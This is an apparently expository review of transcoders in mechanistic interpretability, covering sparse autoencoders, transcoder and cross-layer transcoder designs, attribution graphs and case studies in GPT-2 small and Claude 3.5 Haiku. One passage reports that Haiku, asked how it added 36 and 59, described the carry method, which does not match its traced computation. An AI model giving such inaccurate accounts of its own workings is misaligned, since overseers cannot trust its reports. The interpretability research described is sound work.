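# Transcoders in mechanistic interpretability, 2024 to 2025: from sparse autoencoders to circuit tracing

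## Why sparse autoencoders were not enough for tracing computation

Transcoders are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP layer in a language model while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. Researchers hope to interpret each unit and then trace how one leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) gave the method its first detailed treatment in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They wanted to fix a shortcoming of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool most researchers were using at the time. An SAE finds interpretable units inside a model but gives little help in tracing how the model computes one from another.

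### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with a few hundred entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running vector as the model's residual stream, a channel through which all the layers communicate. If x is the vector at one token position, a layer performs two steps:

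x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each attention and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers can therefore measure how much each component contributed to it. Transformers also rescale the vector before each layer, but researchers can treat the scaling factor as a constant for a given text.

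Attention layers move information between token positions. Each contains several heads that work in parallel, and a head does two separable things. Its "QK circuit" (for query and key) computes a score for the current token and every token before it, which settles where the head looks. Its "OV circuit" (for output and value) is a fixed matrix that settles what the head copies from there:

head output at position t = Σₛ score(t, s) × W_OV x(s)

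Once the scores for a text are known, the rest of this formula is linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore recorded the scores and froze them, and later work on transcoders does the same.

MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) process every token position separately. An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix to get the inputs of a wide row of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. It applies a nonlinear function σ to each neuron and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size:

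MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts.

Elhage and colleagues made most of their progress on toy models with no MLP layers. In these models, multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives "virtual weights", which measure how strongly the two layers are linked, whatever the input text. The team had much less success with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of their work.

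### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Most neurons in an MLP layer are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text that the model encodes, such as "this is in Arabic script". A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, so any further features need directions that overlap with others. This can work if each feature is rare. For example, a network can store two features in a single number, the first as a positive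 value and the second as a negative one. A ReLU on each side recovers whichever is present, and recovery fails only when both occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the error of such a decoder vanishes as the features become rarer, whereas a purely linear decoder always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Overlap also causes interference, which means that a reading of one feature picks up traces of other active features.

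If the superposition hypothesis holds, each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid this by training models whose neurons rarely fire, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. To see why, suppose four equally common, mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and a model has one neuron that is either on or off. The model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron fires for one feature, but ln 2, about 0.7, if it fires for two. Ordinary training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features. The team then turned to extracting features after training.

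### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a vector x of activations from one place in the model and rebuilds it from a few items in a large learned dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has one entry per feature, usually far more entries than x has. Each feature comes with two vectors of its own. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how strongly the feature activates on a given x. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is the direction the feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Dunefsky and colleagues give a made-up illustration: on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might express the model's activations as a "personal pronoun" feature plus an "indirect object" feature plus a "playing sports" feature. Nobody supplies these categories. The SAE learns them by minimising a loss with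 two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations weighted by the constant λ. Researchers care about L0, the average number of features active per token, but L0 is a count and has no useful gradient, so training penalises the sum instead. To judge a finished SAE, they report its L0 and how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction x̂ replaces x.

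Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. In the dictionary they studied most closely, which had 4,096 features, one feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Inspecting individual neurons would not have revealed the feature, since only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only in one of them. The feature is a combination of neurons, 27 of which have a coefficient of at least 0.1. Replacing the layer's activations with all 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The team warned against reading much into these percentages, because the last few points may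 require a very long tail of further features.

Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024, researchers were using SAEs to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Some of the early confidence in SAEs has since faded. SAEs assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The survey treats this as an approximation that holds in some settings and has documented counterexamples. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the units the model uses.

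### Following a feature through an MLP layer

Even a perfect list of features would not show how the model computes one feature from another. Researchers describe this computation as a circuit, a part of the model's computation in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the information flowing between them. To decide which edges matter for a behaviour, they compute an attribution for each edge, a number for how much the earlier node contributes to the later one.

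Suppose one SAE describes the input of an MLP layer and another describes its output. A feature in the first has activation z and decoder vector d, and a feature in the second has activation z′ and encoder vector e. If z rises slightly, the input of the MLP layer shifts along d. Every neuron k that responds to d changes its output, and every one of those changes that lines up with e moves the later feature. Write uₖ for the neuron's input weights, vₖ for its output weights and bₖ for its bias. While the later feature is active, the total effect is

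∂z′/∂z = Σₖ (uₖ · d) × σ′(uₖ · x + bₖ) × (vₖ · e)

The first and last factors depend only on trained weights. The middle factor is the slope of the nonlinear function at the neuron's current input. For ReLU, this slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The slope depends on x, which depends on the text.

SAE features are usually dense combinations of neurons, so the sum can run over thousands of terms, and which terms count changes from token to token. A researcher could work out when one or two neurons switch on, but doing this for thousands is much harder. Even whether the earlier feature excites the later one can depend on the text. In a toy case with two neurons, let the fixed weights contribute +3 through the first and −3 through the second. The earlier feature excites the later one when only the first neuron is on, suppresses it when only the second is on, and has no effect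 when both are on.

The standard attribution multiplies this gradient by the earlier feature's activation, giving z × ∂z′/∂z. The activation z is expected to vary with the input, since a feature that is absent from a text contributes nothing there. But the gradient varies too, so no part of the formula describes the connection in general. Dunefsky and colleagues call a quantity input-dependent if it changes with the text and input-invariant if it follows from the weights alone. They wanted attributions that separate into one factor of each kind, much as the virtual weights of an attention-only model are separate from the activations that pass through them.

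Experiments on the model have the same limit. In activation patching, a researcher reruns the model with one internal activation replaced and observes what changes further on. Dunefsky and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a researcher wants to know what activates a feature after an MLP layer. Patching on one text shows that an earlier feature for Polish surnames is important for activating the later feature. The researcher still doesn't know whether a feature for English surnames would activate it on another text, or whether the Polish-surname feature is sometimes active when the later feature is not. The later feature could therefore stand for Polish names, surnames in general or something narrower than either. Averaging over many texts gives a broader picture but loses which connections mattered on each text. It can also mislead, because positive and negative effects could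 average out to zero, as in the toy case above.

Two earlier projects had tried to get around the problem while keeping SAEs. One was a two-week research sprint by members of the same group in the winter of 2023–24, written up as Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues (2024), *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features by Using MLP Linearization*. They used the gradient at one token of one prompt as a linear approximation of the whole MLP layer, and combined it with the model's weights to make predictions about other inputs. Some predictions were correct. For example, one feature seemed to fire only on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, and the method correctly predicted that it would also fire on a particular Hindi character. For another feature, the approximation suggested that attention played no part, but a more reliable ablation test suggested that it did.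 In a two-layer model, the links between SAE features in the first layer and those in the second were dense. The write-up leaves open whether the model's connections are really that dense or whether the SAEs of the time failed to expose simpler ones.

In *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, Logan Riggs fitted each feature after an MLP layer as a weighted sum of the features before it. The features came from SAEs that Jannik Brinkmann had trained on activations before and after the MLP layers of Pythia-70M, a small open model. One output feature, for example, was roughly 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old" and 0.10 times one for "young". Between 78% and 99% of features, depending on the layer, were close to linear by a threshold that Riggs called somewhat arbitrary, and a few others were strongly nonlinear. Unlike the gradient method's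 results, these weights hold across texts. But they summarise which features tend to occur together in a dataset, and Riggs described the work as correlational, so an earlier feature could have a large weight just because it tends to occur alongside the real cause.

Both projects had to add a model of the MLP layer on top of the SAEs, because SAEs contain none. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input, the activations at one place in the model. Its loss does not depend on how the model produced those activations or what the next layer does with them. Bricken and colleagues recognised that features learned this way could reflect patterns in the text that the network never uses, so they checked for this separately. When they removed the Arabic feature, the model's predictions of Arabic script got worse, which is good evidence that the feature matters to the output but does not explain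 how the model computed it. SAEs on either side of an MLP layer represent its input and output, but the computation between them still runs through the original neurons.

Dunefsky and colleagues took up an idea that two other teams had suggested but not explored in detail. They changed the training target so that the new network receives an MLP layer's input and learns to produce that layer's output. Such a network imitates the layer's computation, and researchers can trace connections through its features instead of through the neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) mapped computations in Anthropic's models using a form of transcoder instead of SAEs because it let them analyse direct interactions between features.

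## The first transcoders and skip transcoders, 2024 to early 2025

Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller trained sparse networks to imitate MLP layers in 2023, before Dunefsky and colleagues did. They were following a suggestion from Max Li, and called the results "MLP stretchers". They wrote in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* that these seemed decent but that they had decided not to pursue the idea. In January 2024, Adly Templeton and three colleagues described the same design in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, under the heading "Predicting Future Activations". They did not yet know whether its features were better or worse than those of an SAE, but they expected it to make circuit analysis much easier. The sparse network reads from and writes to the residual stream, so its weights combine directly with those of earlier and later layers.

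In *sparse mlp distillation*, a researcher reported poor results from training a network to imitate one MLP layer of a small language model trained on children's stories. The network had four times as many neurons as the original layer. About 29% of them wrote in nearly the same direction as an original neuron. These copies were no easier to interpret than the originals, and they accounted for most of the network's performance. The reconstruction error was more than three times that of an SAE for the same layer. A reader who had trained similar networks on another small model replied that the copying almost vanished under a stronger sparsity penalty. The write-up also noted that a network imitating only one MLP layer may miss a feature that several layers build together, a problem that no sparsity penalty fixes.

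Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same architecture and loss, and published them a month before Dunefsky's team in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They called their networks "skip SAEs" because they skip from the MLP layer's input to its output.

### Architecture and loss

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, with x now standing for the input of the MLP layer. Only the first term of the loss changes, because it compares the transcoder's output, TC(x), with that of the MLP layer:

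loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder's encoder and decoder together form a ReLU MLP layer, but one that is much wider than the original and has few neurons active at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. For GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, this gives 24,576 features in place of the 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Training each transcoder took only 60 million tokens of web text and between half an hour and three and a half hours on a single GPU.

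### The connection between two features

The main result of the paper is a short formula for how much one feature contributes to another. Take a feature in a later layer with encoder vector e′ and bias b′. Its activation at a token is

z′ = ReLU(e′ · x′ + b′)

where x′ is the residual stream just before the later MLP layer. While the feature is active, the ReLU changes nothing, so z′ equals e′ · x′ + b′. Because the residual stream is a sum, the dot product splits into one term for the token's embedding and one for each earlier layer. The term for an earlier MLP layer is e′ · MLP(x). If that layer's transcoder is accurate, its output can stand in for the real one. This output is a sum of decoder vectors dⱼ, each multiplied by its feature's activation zⱼ, which gives (leaving out a constant)

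e′ · MLP(x) ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ × (dⱼ · e′)

Each term of the sum is the contribution of one earlier feature. The activation zⱼ depends on the text, but the dot product dⱼ · e′ depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every text. With SAEs, the corresponding weight changed from one token to the next.

This example uses invented numbers and a three-dimensional residual stream. A later feature has encoder vector (0.5, 1, 0.25) and bias −5. An earlier surname feature has decoder vector (1, 0, 2), so its connection to the later feature has weight 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. An earlier year feature has decoder vector (0, 2, 0), so its connection has weight 2. On one text, the surname feature has activation 4 and the year feature 1.5. They contribute 4 and 3, and adding the bias gives the later feature an activation of 2. On a second text, the surname feature has activation 4 but the year feature is off.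 The total is −1, so the later feature stays off. Both weights are positive, so each earlier feature pushes the later one up whenever it is active, but a surname activation of 4 isn't enough to overcome the bias by itself.

The formula covers only direct effects, and its accuracy is limited by the transcoder's accuracy. Two features can also have a large weight between them without ever being active on the same text.

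### Back to the tokens

Taking the same dot product between a feature's encoder vector and each token's embedding gives a list of scores for how strongly each token would activate the feature directly. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list the feature's de-embedding. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish or similar. A researcher can guess what this feature responds to without running the model on any text. For a feature deeper in the model, a researcher can find the first-layer features with the largest weights to it and de-embed those.

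Many features depend on earlier tokens, and this information has to pass through attention heads. For what a head copies from token s to token t, the contribution to a later feature is

score(t, s) × e′ · (W_OV x(s)) = score(t, s) × (W_OVᵀ e′) · x(s)

On the right-hand side, the vector W_OVᵀ e′ acts as an encoder vector at token s. As before, researchers can de-embed it or multiply it by the decoder vectors of features at that token. Because the method keeps attention scores frozen, it can show what a head copied from a token but not why the head attended to it.

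The team's algorithm finds a whole circuit by working backwards from one active feature. It computes the contribution of every earlier feature, every attention head and the token embedding, and keeps the few largest. It then repeats this step from each of those, multiplying contributions along the way and keeping only the strongest paths after each round. Finally, it merges the surviving paths into one graph, counting shared segments only once. Because the search is greedy, it can drop a large group of contributors that are each weak but matter together.

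Ge and colleagues instead prune while computing contributions in a single backward pass. They cut off each unimportant feature as soon as they reach it, so nothing flows through a feature that the final graph leaves out. In GPT-2 small, they traced a feature that is active inside square brackets. A feature for the opening bracket activates it and a feature for the closing bracket suppresses it, mostly through one attention head. They also studied how the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". They found the same attention heads that earlier work had found responsible, but swapping the first two names in the prompt led to a circuit of quite different features, a distinction the earlier work had not made.

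### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Transcoders would be of little use for circuits if their features were harder to interpret than those of SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they were, using layer 15 of the open model Pythia-410M. They drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE with similar sparsity and accuracy, and shuffled them. Without knowing which network each feature came from, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly. The SAE was trained on the MLP layer's input because a transcoder's encoder reads that input too.

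| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three features in 50 could easily be chance. The team also noted which interpretable features responded to one or two particular tokens regardless of context. The SAE had 16 of these and the transcoder had 6, so more of the transcoder's interpretable features depended on context (35 against 22). This gap is larger, but it comes from a single layer of a single model.

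To compare accuracy, the team trained SAEs and transcoders at several levels of sparsity on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the MLP output with the output of each one and measured the model's prediction loss on 3.2 million tokens. At a given L0, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to grow with model size. However, the team had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, and they acknowledged that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

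These tests replaced one layer at a time, but a circuit can run through all of them. When the team replaced all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small at once, the combined errors raised the model's average prediction loss substantially, from 3.59 to 4.23.

### Tracing circuits in GPT-2 small

Researchers who already know which texts activate a feature may accept a circuit because it fits what they know. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore tried to work out what some ninth-layer features respond to without seeing the tokens of any prompt. They could still refer to a prompt by its number, run the model on it and trace circuits.

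In the team's most fully described case study, the strongest contributions at the token itself came from features whose de-embeddings were variants of a semicolon. One token earlier, a feature for years such as 1973 contributed. Two tokens earlier, the contribution came from a feature whose largest weights came from first-layer features for Eastern European and English surnames, and six tokens earlier, from a feature for an opening bracket. The team guessed that the feature under study responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at the texts, the top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Many examples also had a comma before the year, which had not appeared in the circuits. The activation was nearly the same with and without the comma, so its absence from the circuits was correct.

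In the same test, the feature's activation on these citations fell from about 12 in the original model to just under 5 when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers. Another feature, which responds to "caught" as a participle, had an activation of about 20 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball" in the original model. Transcoders in the earlier layers changed these values to 16 and 9, losing much of the distinction. Some guesses were also wrong. The team concluded that one feature responds to "biology" as a subject of study, but it also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics. Their circuits had led them to one cause of the feature and missed the others, which is the kind of error that input-invariant weights should help to prevent.

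The team then studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where it favours two-digit endings above 37. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced this behaviour to a few components, including the eleventh MLP layer, whose neurons they examined. Using transcoders, the team identified the same layer and the same attention head, which carries the first year to that layer. The most important transcoder features respond to starting years in a certain range and raise the probability of the years that follow.

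To compare features with neurons, the team ran all 100 prompts of this form. They ranked the layer's features and neurons by how much their activations varied across the prompts, kept only the top few and set the rest to zero. They scored each version by the probability the model gave to later years minus the probability it gave to earlier or equal ones. With fewer than 24 units, features did better than the same number of neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. This feature raises all years about equally, and the team also plotted the results without it. The comparison supports the claim that transcoders describe the circuit more compactly than neurons do, although a single bad feature can make the description much less accurate. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer. Researchers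 later returned to this circuit with newer methods.

### Skip transcoders

In January 2025, Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed a change to the architecture. A skip transcoder has a second path from input to output, a single matrix with no nonlinearity:

TC(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

The TopK function keeps the K largest feature activations and sets the others to zero. This fixes L0, so the loss no longer needs a sparsity penalty. That penalty also reduced the activations of all features, including those needed for reconstruction.

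The argument for the linear path is that a sparse network can respond to only a few directions of its input at a time. If 32 features are active, then as long as the same 32 stay active, the output depends on the input only through 32 dot products, and any change to the input at right angles to those 32 encoder vectors has no effect. An MLP layer with thousands of neurons can respond to changes in every direction of the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M. A plain transcoder has to either use features to approximate this broad response or leave it out. In a skip transcoder, the matrix W_skip can handle whatever part of the layer's behaviour is close to linear, which leaves the features free for the rest. W_skip starts at zero, so training begins from the same point as for a plain transcoder.

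Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on models including Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used language models as raters, which let them cover far more features than human raters could. One model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. Another model uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in new texts. In the "detection" version, it decides whether a whole text activates the feature. In the "fuzzing" version, some tokens are marked, and it decides whether they are the ones on which the feature is active. The score is the share of correct answers. It measures how well the explanation predicts when the feature is active, but not whether the feature affects later layers as its decoder vector suggests.

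*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) recounts that, by this measure, both kinds of transcoder had more interpretable features on average than SAEs. The skip transcoder's linear path improved reconstruction without lowering the scores. This mattered because on Pythia-160M, plain transcoders had raised the model's prediction loss more than SAEs did, while skip transcoders had not. However, Dunefsky and colleagues had found plain transcoders at least as good as SAEs on all three of their models. Their choice of learning rate may explain part of the disagreement.

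A transcoder can outperform an SAE even though the SAE should find reconstruction easier, since it receives the vector it has to rebuild and the transcoder doesn't. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two in a model designed for testing interpretability methods, in which every MLP output is a combination of a few vectors from a fixed list. An SAE with enough features could in principle rebuild these outputs exactly. The transcoder still did better on every metric, at every sparsity level and with every sparsity mechanism tested, even when it could not represent the layer exactly. The paper attributes this to a real difference between reconstructing a representation and approximating a computation. Ordinary MLP layers are not sparse by design, so the result may not carry over to them.

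Transcoders did not reduce feature absorption, a known fault of SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found skip transcoders no better than SAEs in this respect. Absorption can occur when a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but training for sparsity favors using one feature instead of two. It can therefore add the "begins with S" direction to the decoder vector of the "short" feature and leave the general feature off. The general feature then looks interpretable but is unexpectedly inactive on some words that begin with S. In circuit tracing, a connection through the general feature disappears on those words even though the model is still using the same information.

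Paulo and colleagues did not trace any circuits. The linear path makes tracing harder to do well, because an earlier feature can affect a later one through W_skip without passing through any of the transcoder's features. The strength of such a connection is still a fixed weight, e′ · (W_skip d), but no interpretable unit explains it. Paulo and colleagues' scores could not be used to measure how much of a model's computation would take this route. Researchers examined that only later, when they used skip transcoders in attribution graphs.

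## Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs, March 2025

The transcoders described so far each imitate a single MLP layer, so a feature that several layers build together or repeat appears as several separate features. This probably happens often, because two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, each supplying part of the same feature. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed training one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on many layers at once. In their hypothetical example, two features stay in the residual stream for five layers and combine into a third feature from the middle layer onwards. An ideal crosscoder would find three features, whereas separate SAEs would find 13, and most of the causal links between those 13 would run from a feature to its own copy one layer later.

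The team trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer research model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that the SAEs had learned many of the same things. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. The team also tried the first cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They warned that tracing causes through features that skip layers would probably give a causal account that differs from what happens inside the model.

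### Training a cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues made CLTs the basis of their circuit-tracing method in March 2025. A CLT feature in layer k has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for every layer from k to the last. If xˡ is the residual stream that the MLP in layer l reads and yˡ is the MLP's output, the CLT computes

zˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_dec(k→l) zᵏ, for k = 1, …, l

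JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. The second line rebuilds one layer's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones, so all layers have to train together:

loss = Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c × ‖dᵢˡ‖ × zᵢˡ)

Here dᵢˡ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at 1, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features than a plain sum of activations would be. The factor ‖dᵢˡ‖ ensures that shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate doesn't reduce the penalty.

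The team trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features across all layers, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. A CLT takes more compute per feature than a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) because of its extra decoder vectors, but it needs fewer features. With equal training compute, the team found CLTs better on some measures and about as good on others.

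CLTs are still hard to train well. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained several on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. With JumpReLU and a penalty aimed at a chosen L0, 41% of features had stopped activating by the end of training, and 32% of the variance in the MLP outputs remained unexplained. Their version, which keeps the 360 highest-scoring features per token across all layers, left only 3% of features inactive but 27% of the variance unexplained. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct.

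### The replacement model and its local version

A trained CLT can be used to build a replacement model, in which the CLT's reconstructions replace the outputs of all the original model's MLP layers and attention works as usual. Errors in early layers change the inputs to later features, so the CLT has to work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose these prompts at random from public text but, to exclude trivial predictions, kept only cases in which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure therefore does not measure agreement on ordinary text.

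A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer. The team therefore builds a local replacement model for each prompt they study, in three steps:

1. They replace the MLP layers with the CLT.
2. They record the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run on the prompt, and freeze them.
3. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction.

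The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and outputs exactly because its error terms make up any difference, even with a very bad CLT. The team compares it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. To find out whether the two models compute the output in the same way, researchers have to perturb both and compare the results.

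### Building an attribution graph

The local replacement model contains no nonlinearities other than those of its features, so the team can draw its computation as an attribution graph. The graph has four types of node:

- **Embedding nodes** represent the tokens of the prompt.
- **Feature nodes** represent active features, each at one token position.
- **Error nodes** represent the error terms. They have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one ends there.
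- **Output nodes** represent candidate next tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses similar graphs, includes just enough candidates to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has weight

A(s→t) = zₛ × w(s→t)

where zₛ is the activation of s. The factor w(s→t) adds up every linear path from s to t, both directly along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. This extends the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues to features that write to several layers. For the direct path, all the decoder vectors that s writes before t reads are added together, and the sum is multiplied by t's encoder vector. The weights of all edges into t add up exactly to the value that t's JumpReLU receives.

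The direct part of w is the same for every prompt, but the attention part is specific to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also studied the direct weights alone, hoping to describe circuits that hold across prompts. Because millions of features share one residual stream, many pairs have large weights by accident, a problem called interference. In a sample of 1,000 features, many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Rescaling each weight by how often its two features are active together made the strongest connections much easier to interpret. But the rescaled weights depend on a dataset, which researchers had hoped to avoid by using input-invariant weights.

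Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the team prunes it. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide by the total entering each node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, if one feature supplies 60% of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 50% of the output node's input, that path adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the first feature's influence on the output. The team ranks nodes by this influence and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then prune edges similarly, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable.

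### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can check a feature on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". For each feature active on the equals sign, they plotted its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The prompt's attribution graph has two main routes to the answer. One leads from features for the rough size of each number to a feature for sums near 92. The other leads from features for the last digits to a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and then to one for sums ending in 5. The routes meet at features for sums ending in 95, and Haiku outputs "95".

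The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in an addition table. Such features are necessary because a single feature cannot detect a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature's input to the JumpReLU is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, so the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that is active on both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, even though neither equals 5. Intermediate features for particular pairs avoid this problem.

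The team then tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they set the "ends in 6" features to the negative of their usual value, the features for "6 plus 9" and for sums ending in 5 became weaker, while the rough-size route stayed mostly intact. Haiku confidently output "98", which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas the same pattern would predict 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6. The experiments support the separation into two routes better than they support any exact account of how the digits combine.

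The same "6 plus 9" feature is active on some text with no visible arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study of Haiku, reports that it was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the publication year, 1995. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed Haiku's predicted year to 1998. When the team asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, which does not match the graph.

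The companion study traced several other behaviours. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones produced "Sacramento". When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the team injected features for a chosen end word into 25 other poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. They also found that features for "can't answer" are on by default in conversations, and that features for familiar people or topics suppress them. When the team activated the features for familiar names on a question about an invented person, Haiku made up an answer. Lindsey and colleagues selected these cases because the method had worked on them. They estimated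 that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Shorter paths and their cost

The team used two scores to measure how much of a graph its features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The table gives figures for two example prompts, both using 10 million features on the 18-layer model.

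| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so at each step the PLTs explain about as much as the CLT. The PLTs' longer paths could account for most of the gap in replacement scores. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. Across 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the graphs more than any other change. Both kinds of transcoder also did much better than a baseline that used the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero.

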